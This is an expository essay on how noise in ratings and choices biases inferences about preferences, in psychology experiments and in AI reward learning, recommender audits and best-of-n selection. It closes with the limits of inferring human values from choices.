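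O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that 80 to 90 per cent of the experiments are consistent with stable preferences even under the strongest assumptions. That is correct but not very reassuring, because the test is weak. With 100 people, a result is significant only if one share is above about 58 per cent and the other below about 42. The 51 and 12 per cent in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment would count as consistent, since 51 per cent is too close to half. If the strongest assumptions held everywhere, chance should put no more than about 5 per cent of experiments significantly outside the limits. The actual figures of 20 and 12 per cent suggest that stability or one of the other assumptions fails in at least some experiments.

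### What the individual answers add

The 424 experiments come from two studies, one of which is *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026). Participants valued a lottery by going down a list of rising amounts and marking where they would switch from one option to the other. They also made a separate choice at one amount, which the experimenters picked at random from a small set. Because each valuation task had several possible amounts, O'Donoghue and colleagues could sort the experiments into 84 groupings, averaging 815 people each.

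They first looked at people whose own valuation was almost exactly the amount on offer. Because of regression to the mean, we shouldn't expect these people to split evenly between the two options. If a woman values a lottery at $25 and the average valuation is $20, her true value is probably between the two, so she should take a sure $25 more than half the time. If the offer and her valuation are both below average, she should take it less than half the time.

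When the offer was above average, 63 per cent took the safer option, as the model predicts. But 55 per cent still took it when the offer was below average, which contradicts the model. The prediction assumes symmetric preferences and errors, however, and the valuations were skewed, with a median $2.77 above the mean.

The more powerful test assumes that preferences and errors all follow bell curves. With y for the sure amount, w for the person's own valuation and w̄ for the average valuation,

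P(takes the sure amount) = Φ( α + β₁(y − w̄) + β₂(y − w) )

If preferences are stable, α is zero and β₂/(β₁ + β₂) is the reliability of the valuations. The formula then compares the offer with a weighted average of w and w̄, using the same weights that classical test theory uses to estimate a true score. An α above zero means people are more cautious when they choose than when they state a value.

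This method rejected stable preferences in 65 of the 84 groupings. A second method, which estimates the averages for choices and valuations together, rejected them in 69. Earlier researchers had reported that choices were consistently more cautious than valuations, but neither method showed this. Choices were more cautious in 54 per cent of groupings by the first method and 48 per cent by the second.

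Whether people were more cautious in their choices or their valuations depended on the options. They were more cautious in their choices when these were between a sure amount and a lottery with two outcomes. Someone whose valuation and offer were both average would take the sure amount about 62 per cent of the time, instead of the 50 per cent that stable preferences predict. When the lottery had three outcomes, people were more cautious in their valuations, and the figure was about 40 per cent. There was no clear pattern for choices between two lotteries with two outcomes each.

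### Why the verdict changed

The same data look stable when we compare only the shares of answers favouring an option, and unstable when we use the individual answers, because a share is weak evidence of where people's preferences lie. Suppose people value a lottery at $20 on average but choose as if it were worth $15. Suppose also that individual answers have standard deviations of $14 for valuations and $24 for choices, which is typical of O'Donoghue and colleagues' estimates. If the alternative is a sure $25, 64 per cent of valuations and 66 per cent of choices favour the sure amount, so the two measures seem to agree even though their averages differ by $5.

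One share is above half and the other below half only if the offer is between $15 and $20. Even at $17.50, an experimenter would need about 400 people for a roughly 50% chance of a significant result. If she uses several different offers and has everyone's valuations, she can estimate the $15 and $20 figures directly.

A rejection still doesn't prove that people's preferences differ between tasks, since one of the other assumptions may be wrong. The skewed valuations are one reason to suspect this, and the results for three-outcome lotteries are another. If preferences are stable, the covariance of the two measures divided by the variance of the valuations equals the valuations' reliability, which can't exceed 1. The typical estimates imply a reliability of about 1.3 for three-outcome lotteries, compared with about 0.5 for the other two kinds of comparison. For three-outcome lotteries, then,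 either the two tasks differ by more than a constant shift or the bell-curve model doesn't fit.

People may also combine the same information differently in different tasks. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that people ranked gambles differently when rating their attractiveness than when pricing them. Under some conditions, people seemed to add probability and payoff when rating a gamble and to multiply them when pricing it. Averaging the two answers would then mix two ways of judging a gamble, and the result might not match either.

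An analyst can allow for a difference between choices and valuations by including a separate shift for each kind of task, but with only two measures she can estimate only the gap between them. If choices imply $15 and valuations imply $20, the data can't show whether the preference is $15, $20 or something else. She has to decide which task is closer to the decision she cares about, or find a third kind of evidence.

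O'Donoghue and colleagues see no clear reason to think that either valuations or choices are less biased, and they recommend collecting both. They find valuations more precise, with choices varying about twice as much in dollar terms. But in the seven online tasks, people made fewer mistakes when they compared two things than when they scored them, so we can't assume that one kind of answer is always less noisy.

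### Using a noisy rating as a predictor

Even when both measures reflect the same stable preference, the obvious way to combine them gives the wrong answer. Suppose people will pay an extra dollar for the Monet for every point by which they truly prefer it to the Kandinsky. A researcher who doesn't know this fits a straight line that predicts the extra payment from the gap between their ratings. The slope she gets is

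slope = true slope × reliability of the rated gap

With a reliability of 0.5, she finds 50 cents per point instead of a dollar, because half of the variation in the ratings is noise, which doesn't affect what people pay. Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation".

The problem is worse if she predicts choices instead. In the bell-curve model with the usual noise levels, the probability of taking the Monet is Φ(1.41 × the true difference). In terms of the rated gap, it is Φ(0.50 × the gap), so the coefficient falls by almost two-thirds. Shrinking the gap halves the coefficient to 0.71, and the remaining uncertainty about people's preferences acts as extra choice noise, which lowers it to 0.50. The researcher may conclude that people choose more carelessly than they do.

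Noise in a rating can also make some other effect look too large. Kluger, Lobell and Owen (2023), who study air pollution, note that people sometimes wrongly claim that measurement error simply pushes estimates towards zero. In free-choice experiments, the problem arises when a researcher tries to remove old preferences by controlling for the first ratings. Among people who gave both posters the same rating, those who take the Monet should later rate it 0.40 higher than the Kandinsky, and those who take the Kandinsky should later rate it 0.40 higher than the Monet. The regression attributes this difference of 0.80 to choosing, although nobody's preference has changed, because the first ratings captured only part of the old preferences.

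### Asking twice

One solution is to have people rate the options twice and use one rating to correct the other. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the only thing the two rated gaps share is the true difference. The researcher can then replace the variance of the first gap, which includes noise, with the covariance of the two gaps, which doesn't:

ordinary slope = cov(payment, first gap) / var(first gap)

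corrected slope = cov(payment, second gap) / cov(first gap, second gap)

Suppose the true differences and the rating errors both have a variance of 1. The ordinary slope is then 1/2, and the corrected slope is 1/1, which matches the true value of one dollar per point. Economists call the second rating an instrument. In *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) developed methods for handling such errors in experiments and applied them to repeated surveys of Caltech students, who had money at stake in their answers. They replicated three classic experiments and found that accounting for measurement error changed the results substantially.

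The correction makes the estimate less precise: when the two gaps have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error at least doubles. The correction also assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful if people remember their first answers. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the corrected slope is 67 cents, which is better than 50 but still too low. *Assessing Measurement Error in Linear Instrumental Variables Models* (Li, 2025) shows how to bound the answer when the errors may be related to the instrument, the true value or the other predictors.

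The usual free-choice experiment includes two ratings, but the choice comes between them. If choosing changes preferences, the second rating doesn't measure the same thing as the first. A researcher therefore needs two ratings before the choice, which the rate-rate-choose control provides.

When each rating was collected only once, instrumental variables can sometimes be built from the existing data. *Measurement Error-Robust Causal Inference via Constructed Instrumental Variables* (2024) proposes a way to do this without prior knowledge of the errors. The method requires, among other conditions, that the outcome depend linearly on the noisy variables. This condition fails for the probability of choosing the Monet, which levels off near 0 and 100 per cent.

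### One model for both

The other solution is to write down a single model that produces both the ratings and the choices, and to find the noise levels that make the observed answers most likely. For one pair of posters, the likelihood is

L = ∫ p(δ) × p(d | δ) × P(choice | δ) dδ

The likelihood for one pair is a sum over every possible true difference δ. Each term is how common δ is, times how likely it is to produce the rated gap d, times how likely it is to produce the choice. Multiplying the likelihoods for independent pairs gives a score for any set of noise levels, and a computer searches for the set with the highest score. With those noise levels, the two-option update from earlier gives an estimate for each pair. The noise levels determine how much the ratings and choices each count, so neither needs a weight chosen by hand.

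O'Donoghue and colleagues' second method works this way. It also accounts for the imprecision of price lists, which show only the range in which someone's valuation lies.

However, one rating and one choice for each pair of posters aren't enough to find the noise levels. Consider two possibilities:

| | Variance of true differences | Rating noise | Choice noise | Expected difference after a tied pair |
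|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy ratings, careful choices | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Accurate ratings, careless choices | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.24 | 0.16 |

In both cases, the rated gaps have a variance of 2 and people take the higher-rated poster with probability Φ(0.5 × the gap). More data of this kind could not distinguish the two cases, yet a choice between tied posters reveals two and a half times as much in the first case as in the second. A second rating before the choice would distinguish them, because the two rated gaps would have a correlation of 0.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

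Raising a sure offer by a dollar changes its value by a known amount, so varying the offer shows how much choices vary in dollars. But this doesn't separate differences between people from the noise in their choices. O'Donoghue and colleagues could estimate only the total of the two, and inferred that choices are noisier by assuming that preferences vary equally in both tasks.

The model can also include second ratings and a term for the effect of choosing. If the second ratings favour the chosen option more than fixed preferences would predict, the excess is an estimate of that effect. Such a model can use every pair, including those whose first ratings were far apart. But if it misdescribes the noise, the estimated effect will be wrong too. A control group that chooses only after both ratings provides a check that depends less on how the errors are distributed.

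### When is it safe to pick pairs by their ratings?

Experimenters from Brehm onwards have used people's first ratings to decide which options to offer them. This doesn't introduce bias if the rule for choosing options uses only the recorded ratings. The rule adds a factor to the likelihood, the probability of offering a pair given its ratings. That factor is then the same for every possible δ, so it comes outside the integral and doesn't affect which noise levels or preferences fit best.

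Picking pairs this way is therefore harmless if the model includes the ratings used to select them and the rating errors are independent of the choice errors. The same conditions apply when engineers filter training data by earlier scores. The model should also include the ratings of options that nobody had to choose between, because the rated difference never varies among tied pairs.

Leaving the ratings out causes errors in both directions. Suppose an analyst receives only the choices and treats the pairs as random. For a tied pair, she will estimate a difference of 0.65 in favour of the chosen poster, when it should be 0.40, because she doesn't know that the ratings had already made a large difference unlikely. If the ratings differed by one point and the person chose the lower-rated poster, she will again estimate 0.65, when it should be 0.07.

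Shared errors are harder to notice because they can be present even when every rating is in the model and the selection rule is known. Suppose the woman rates the posters and chooses between them in the same bad light, giving the two errors a correlation of 0.5. If her ratings differ by one point, she will choose the higher-rated poster 81 per cent of the time. If the errors were independent, even perfectly accurate choices would agree with the ratings only 76 per cent of the time. A researcher who knows how reliable the ratings are can therefore treat agreement above that level as a sign that the errors are related.

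Selection can also depend on something nobody recorded. If an experimenter sees a participant hesitate over the Kandinsky and offers it for that reason, the experimenter has used information about δ that the model doesn't contain.

Dropping people after they choose is a different problem from picking pairs beforehand. If the analyst removes everyone whose choice contradicted their ratings, all the remaining choices agree with the ratings, so a model fitted to them will overestimate the accuracy of both. She could correct for this by dividing each person's likelihood by the probability that the person would stay in the sample, but keeping everyone is simpler.

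## Where does the same error arise when AI systems learn from human choices?

Engineers who train AI systems on human judgements also have to reconcile noisy scores with noisy choices. They can repeat the psychologists' error when they discard choices that contradict an earlier score, when they check whether a system has changed its users' tastes, and when they pick whichever option scores highest.

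### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reward learning means fitting a numerical model of what people want to their answers, so that an AI system can pursue it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The clips lasted a second or two, and contractors took three to five seconds to say which behaviour they preferred. The method then works like this:

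1. A neural network, the reward model, gives each clip a score, r.
2. A formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first clip.
3. Training adjusts the network until it gives the recorded choices the highest possible probability.
4. A second network learns to act in ways that earn high scores.

The formula in the second step is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

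P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp( −(r(A) − r(B)) ))

This is the logit rule for choosing between posters, with the amount of noise, s, fixed at 1, so the scores are in units of choice noise. If 75 per cent of answers favour A, the best-fitting difference in scores is 1.1, the natural logarithm of 75/25. If people answered more carelessly and the share fell to 60 per cent, the difference would fall to 0.4, even though they liked A as much as before.

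Maximizing the likelihood of all the recorded choices, as in the third step, is the same as minimizing the sum of

loss = −log P(recorded choice)

The loss is 0.31 if the person picks an option one point ahead and 1.31 if she picks one a point behind. If she picks an option six points behind, it is 6.0, so one careless answer about an obvious pair can outweigh many careful ones. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time:

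P = 0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.05

No answer then has a probability below 5 per cent, and the loss can't exceed 3.0.

Engineers still use the Bradley–Terry model, now mostly for language models, where people compare two responses to the same request. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models with the unmodified Bradley–Terry formula in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and the best one beat every other open reward model on seven benchmarks. Among older reward models built on the same base, they found that versions with a modified loss did worse on average than the original version. They attribute their own models' success to cleaner data.

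Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version that allows for a share ε of reversed labels:

corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) × loss(label as recorded) − ε × loss(label reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε)

The corrected loss, averaged over the labelling mistakes, equals the loss that correct labels would have given. But the engineer has to know the error rate ε, and the correction becomes unstable as ε approaches one half because its denominator, 1 − 2ε, approaches zero. The denominator is 0.6 when ε is 20 per cent and 0.1 when it is 45 per cent.

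### How noisy are the answers?

The guide says that noise rates of 5 to 20 per cent cover most real data, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that noise in public preference datasets ranges from very little to nearly 50 per cent. It also notes that complex or ambiguous requests produce more disagreement, so a single ε won't fit every pair.

Asking the same person twice is a more direct check. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. One response in each pair was written with access to personal information about them, and the other without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again and preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time.

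If preferences stay fixed and each answer is wrong with probability ε, two answers agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Agreement of 68 per cent then implies an ε of 20 per cent, the top of the guide's range. This estimate may be too high, because tastes can drift in three days and a second answer of "about the same" counts as a disagreement. The sample is also small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 57 to 77 per cent, even if we ignore that the answers came from only ten people.

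Repeated judgements appear more consistent when the question depends less on taste. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again in the opposite order. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases and never changed it by more than a point.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistencies in existing data. When the same person rated the harmfulness of two prompts with equivalent meanings on a scale from 0 to 100, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This example comes from a set of cases selected for inconsistency, so it doesn't indicate how common such answers are.

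Agreement between different people is often low. Researchers usually report it as weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.27 for a dataset in which annotators' preferences diverged on 39 per cent of pairs, and 0.39 for one in which they diverged on 24 per cent.

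The measured rate of disagreement depends heavily on how researchers count ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44 per cent of the time but contradicted each other outright only 10 per cent of the time. Disagreement between people also includes real differences in taste, so we can't estimate ε from it without repeated answers from the same person.

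### Dropping the answers that don't fit

Brehm left out the students who chose the article they had rated lower. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a similar rule for training data. Each response has a quality grade, such as "good" or "normal", and if the chosen response has a lower grade than the rejected one, the researchers remove the pair as a logical contradiction. But grades and choices are both noisy, so they can disagree without a logical contradiction.

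Scores can miss preferences that appear in choices. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators scored two responses and then chose between them, as in the first two steps of a free-choice experiment. When the responses had equal scores for helpfulness, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases.

Suppose a dataset contains many pairs whose scores differ by one point. In the bell-curve model, with the usual noise levels, their true differences average 0.50. If an engineer removes the 31 per cent of pairs in which the person chose the lower-scored option, the average true difference among the rest rises to 0.75. That average is correct for the pairs that remain, but too high for new pairs with the same scores.

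The effect on a fitted Bradley–Terry model can be more extreme. If the score gap is the model's only input, fitting it to all the choices places the two options 0.81 apart. After the filter, every choice favours the higher score, so a wider estimated gap always fits better and the data set no upper limit on it.

Many of the removed choices are correct. When the scores differ by one point, 54 per cent of the choices that contradict them match the person's true preference, compared with only about a third when the scores differ by two points. Distrusting a contradictory choice is therefore more reasonable when the scores are far apart.

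This bias is inferred from the model. Most published experiments test instead whether filtering improves a system's benchmark results, which it usually does. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trained two language models with and without the pairs that a separate reward model disagreed with. Removing those pairs improved results on almost all benchmarks.

*WorldPM* (2025) filtered preference data from two question-and-answer websites in the same way:

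| Training data | Accuracy on human preferences | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Quora, filtered | 62.2 | 85.4 | 74.4 |
| StackExchange | 62.8 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| StackExchange, filtered | 63.5 | 84.9 | 73.5 |

RewardBench and RM-Bench test whether a reward model rates the better of two responses higher in areas such as conversation, safety, mathematics and code. Filtering the Quora data raised benchmark scores by 13 to 16 points but improved the prediction of human preferences by only 2. So the filter seems to remove labels that don't reflect quality, but it does much less to recover what people like. The benchmarks check only whether a model ranks two responses correctly, so they would not detect a gap of 0.75 that should have been 0.50.

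Liu and colleagues went further by reversing labels. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to their training data didn't improve on their first model, but adding filtered pairs did. Results improved again when they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in pairs that had failed their checks. This is good evidence that many of those labels were wrong. However, their large automatic stage used only pairs that people hadn't originally labelled, so the result is better evidence about machine errors than about human choices that contradict a score.

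They also tested how human annotators should check labels. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. This could be chance, since the subsets of data they compared already differed by up to 0.6 points. When annotators also had search engines, other tools and written guidance for each pair, the score rose to 74.2. Measuring the preference better seems to help more than collecting another quick opinion.

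Some studies support removing close calls as well. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) simulated datasets in which 10 to 80 per cent of the pairs had choice probabilities near 50/50, and found that the fitted rewards led to worse decisions as that share rose. But the simulation replaced clear pairs with ambiguous ones, so it doesn't show that an engineer who already has ambiguous pairs should discard them.

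In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 74 per cent of their strong preferences and 59 per cent of their slight ones, so the researchers discarded the slight ones, leaving 291 of 673 answers. The difference between the two rates isn't statistically significant (p = 0.17 if the answers are independent). Even if both rates are accurate, they imply errors of about 15 and 29 per cent, so a slight preference still carries about a third as much information as a strong one about which response someone prefers.

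The model trained on the strong preferences correctly predicted 72.8 per cent of such answers. With an error rate of 15 per cent, a model that knew everyone's true preferences would match about 85 per cent of their answers. The trained model was therefore well below the limit, even though people agree with themselves only 74 per cent of the time.

### Agreement after filtering

Dropping answers that contradict a consensus makes the remaining answers look reliable, however noisy they were. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five annotators compared each pair of responses on a six-point scale, from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped the pair if those differed by more than two points. They then dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero. Agreement between annotators (kappa) rose from 0.489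 to 0.878, which they took as a sign of good reliability.

We can work out what a similar filter would do to three people who answer completely at random:

| | Kappa in *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Kappa for three random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 0.489 | 0 |
| After dropping pairs with a wide spread | 0.843 | 0.83 |
| After also dropping averages near zero | 0.878 | 0.86 |

The real annotators weren't guessing, since the spread rule dropped only 10 per cent of their pairs and would have dropped 72 per cent of the random ones. But kappa is high after filtering in both cases, so the kappa before filtering, 0.489, is the better measure of agreement. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, applied much the same filter to a newer dataset of over 40,000 pairs and reported a kappa of 0.890, which they acknowledge is partly due to the filtering.

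Filtering out inconsistent annotators, rather than individual answers, can change which prompts are judged harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgement on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. The rating scale could produce part of this pattern, because a strict annotator who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A filter for consistency would then favour strict annotators whether or not they were more careful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

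The alternative is to use both the scores and the choices. Wang and colleagues did this for *HelpSteer2-Preference* by training a reward model to predict helpfulness scores, then training it further on the choices. The resulting model scored 93.7 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 93.0 for scores alone and 92.7 for choices alone. The gain is small, and the choices had already been through the consensus filter, but this method required no rule for deciding which of two conflicting answers to discard.

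### Which pairs to ask about

Since close pairs are the most informative, engineers often select comparisons instead of drawing them at random. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random. Liu and colleagues collect up to eight similar pairs for each pair their current model gets wrong. For each pair it gets right, they collect up to 8 × (1 − p) similar pairs, rounded up, where p is the probability the model gave its prediction.

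As with posters picked by their ratings, neither rule has to bias the fitted rewards if the engineers keep the earlier answers that guided the selection.

Simulations of such methods can also make people look too reliable. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) set its simulated people to answer in line with their preferences about 95 per cent of the time. Two such answers to the same question would agree about 90 per cent of the time, far above the 68 per cent in the three-day test. *ABC-Align* (2026) adds bell-curve noise to each simulated choice, as in the poster examples. It describes about 30 per cent of its pairs as ambiguous, but with its listed settings the noise would reverse only 2 or 3 per cent of the labels. A method that works at these noise levels may not work with real annotators.

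### Did the system change its users?

Recommender systems choose what people see on shopping, news and video sites, and critics worry that these systems change what people like. Suppose an auditor asks users of a streaming service to rate some films. A woman gives a thriller and a comedy the same rating, the service recommends both, and she picks the thriller. Before she watches it, the auditor asks her to rate the films again.

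As with the tied posters, the thriller will now be 0.40 ahead on average, even if neither the service nor the act of choosing has influenced her. An auditor who compares users who picked the thriller with users who picked the comedy will find a difference of 0.80 and may report that the service is making its users' tastes diverge.

The error can arise even if the user makes no choice during the audit. If the service promotes films similar to those she has clicked on, it uses evidence about her tastes that her first ratings lacked. The promoted films will tend to be ones she likes more than those ratings indicated, so her later ratings of them should be higher whether or not promotion affects her. With films she first rated far apart, regression to the mean could instead hide a real influence.

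The auditor needs a rate-rate-choose control to separate the influence from what the choice reveals. In this control, a random half of the users rate the films twice before picking one. With one tied pair per user and the usual noise levels, she would need about 2,100 users in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an influence of 0.1 points.

This control measures the effect of picking a film. To measure the effect of the recommendations, the auditor should randomize them and compare the whole groups, whatever their members clicked on. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes such an experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair, which showed 95 per cent of customers its usual recommendations and the other 5 per cent whatever was popular. The usual recommendations led to more searches and clicks. That comparison is fair, but it would not be if the analysts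 looked only at customers who had clicked. Clicks also don't show whether anyone's tastes changed.

That auditors would find false influence is an inference from the model and from the experiments in psychology. The audits and models below don't test it, but they leave room for it:

- *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) gives an example in which users' ratings equal their true preferences. An audit built on that example would treat every change in a rating as a change in preference.
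- *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares news readers' stated interests with their clicks. The category they clicked on most was among their stated interests in 77 per cent of cases. It has only current profiles, so it can't show a change in either direction.
- *SimUSER* (2025) had 50 simulated users, played by a language model, browse a service that recommended only action and horror films. They came to rate those genres more highly, particularly after more than 20 pages. Because the researchers picked the genres, the users' own choices can't explain the rise, but it tells us about a language model's behaviour and not about people's.

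*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes a proposal for recommenders to estimate how they shift people's preferences and avoid undesirable shifts. If such a system relied on ratings from before and after a choice, it could mistake a long-standing taste for one it had created, and steer users away from things they had always liked.

### Picking the highest score

Many AI systems generate several options, score each one, and use the one with the highest score. That score is usually too high, because an option is more likely to win if noise raised its score. J. Richard Harrison and James March described the resulting disappointment in 1984, and James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) classifies the curse as a form of regression to the mean.

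Suppose the options' true values average zero and have a variance of 1, as does the noise in their scores:

| Number of options | Average score of the winner | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

The winner's true value is half its score because the scores have a reliability of 0.5. A person who chooses between two rated posters gives us new evidence about her preference, but a machine that picks the highest score adds no evidence because its choice depends only on the existing scores, including their errors.

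Picking the highest score can still be right. In the table, the winner's true value keeps rising as the number of options grows. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of many responses on five difficult tests, having more responses to choose from improved the results, except for one small model on one test. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that someone who only wants the best option needs to choose correctly, and it doesn't matter to her if the winner's estimated value is too high.

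When some scores are noisier than others, an option with a lower score can have a higher expected value. If the average is zero, an option with a score of 3 and a reliability of 0.3 has an expected value of 0.9, while an option with a score of 2 and a reliability of 0.8 has an expected value of 1.6.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the curse in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, tested them on a small set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also tested the final instructions on 600 questions not used for selection. When a model used the same 16 selection questions in every round, its final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the other 600. With 256 selection questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

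After the first rewrite, most new versions of the instructions were worse. Only 4 to 39 per cent were real improvements, depending on the model and task, which means many apparent gains were luck. Stricter rules for accepting a new version didn't reliably help over a whole run.

These experiments used questions with correct answers, so they don't directly measure what happens when a system optimizes a model of human preferences. Hu and Tang describe the over-optimization of reward models as the corresponding phenomenon. The statistics of selection are the same, but reward models can also make errors that repeat across many responses. To correct a misleading score, Hu and Tang test the first and last versions on fresh questions. With 64 fresh questions, the reported gain was right on average, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

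## What can choice data not reveal about human values?

Suppose an engineer has as many of people's ratings and choices as she wants, and knows exactly how noisy both are. She can predict what people will choose about as well as anyone could, but she still doesn't know whether they are choosing what they value or making the same mistake every time.

### One record with three explanations

Suppose 100 people choose between the Monet and the Kandinsky, and choose again a week later. Of these, 41 take the Monet both times and 41 take the Kandinsky both times. Nine switch from the Monet to the Kandinsky, and nine switch the other way. At least three explanations fit these numbers exactly.

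| Explanation | What people value | How they choose |
|---|---|---|
| Stable preferences with random errors | Half prefer the Monet and half the Kandinsky | They take the poster they like less 10 per cent of the time |
| A different preference with a systematic bias | Everyone prefers the Kandinsky | They take the poster their guests would admire, which is the Monet for half of them, and slip 10 per cent of the time |
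| A preference changed by the first choice | Nobody prefers either poster at first | They toss a coin, come to prefer the poster they took, and take it again 82 per cent of the time |

In the first explanation, two choices agree with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The second gives the same probability, with the guests' taste in place of the person's own. Data from a million people would fit all three explanations equally well, but a system that buys posters for them should act differently in each case. If the second explanation is right, the system should buy everyone the Kandinsky.

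A third choice would help a little to distinguish the first explanation from the third. Among people who took the Monet and then the Kandinsky, the first explanation predicts an even split, while the third predicts that 82 per cent will go back to the Monet. But the third explanation can also predict an even split if we let every choice shift the preference. Suppose someone's chance of taking the Monet is 50 per cent at the start, 82 per cent after taking it once, 89 per cent after taking it twice, and 50 per cent after taking each poster once. The two explanations then make the same predictions for all three choices. These percentages are what an analyst who believed in fixed preferences would predict from each person's earlier choices, so the same method works for a record of any length.

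Experiments with blind choices can test whether choosing changes preferences. The second explanation is harder to rule out. We could ask people to choose a poster for a room their guests never enter. If they all took the Kandinsky, most of us would conclude that they had preferred it all along, which assumes that people show what they value when nobody is looking. Someone could reply that people judge paintings better with their guests in mind.

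### Separating values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They describe a person in two parts. Her reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what she wants. Her planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all her skill, biases and blunders. Her policy, π, is the complete list of what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her policy if

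p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows a person's policy π perfectly, so watching her for longer can't help. The observer still can't infer her reward function R from π alone, because every R is compatible with π. There is always a planner that ignores R and produces π anyway.

Some of the compatible pairs are absurd, even though they all produce the same behaviour. She may want nothing and act as she does anyway. She may be perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what she does in each situation. Or she may hate everything she does and always pick the worst action available.

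A machine that acts on the wrong reward function could do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, there is a reward function compatible with the observed choices under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simpler explanation. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Running p on R produces π for any compatible pair, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The programs for the absurd pairs are hardly any longer. For the woman who wants to do exactly what she does, the program needs π, a line that gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else, and a line that picks the highest number. A preference for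 short programs therefore ranks the absurd pairs among the best.

Choice data also don't reveal whether a person is pursuing a goal or its opposite. Suppose a planner and a reward function R together give a sensible account of a woman's choices. If we reverse the sign of every number in R and add a step to the planner that reverses them back, the new program is barely longer and produces identical behaviour, but under the new R she wants to avoid everything she wanted under the old one.

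These results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the correct pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible pairs need much longer programs than absurd ones. They reason that a sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes would need thousands of details like this.

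The reversed pair doesn't depend on that conjecture, and it is the more worrying result. A machine that assigned equal probability to a goal and its opposite would have no reason to help people rather than harm them.

### Assumptions, other evidence and asking

In practice, everyone who infers preferences makes assumptions. Chen and Risen assumed that people take what they prefer more than half the time. That assumption rules out the woman who always picks the worst action and the second explanation of the poster choices, in which people with Monet-loving guests take the poster they prefer only 10 per cent of the time.

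Armstrong and Mindermann accept that a few modest assumptions might be enough to infer people's values from their choices. They call these assumptions normative because no amount of observation can supply them. They also point out that people constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

A modest assumption about how choices reflect preferences fails when a bias is strong. Someone who wants to give up smoking may still buy cigarettes every day, and using Chen and Risen's rule, we would infer that she prefers to smoke.

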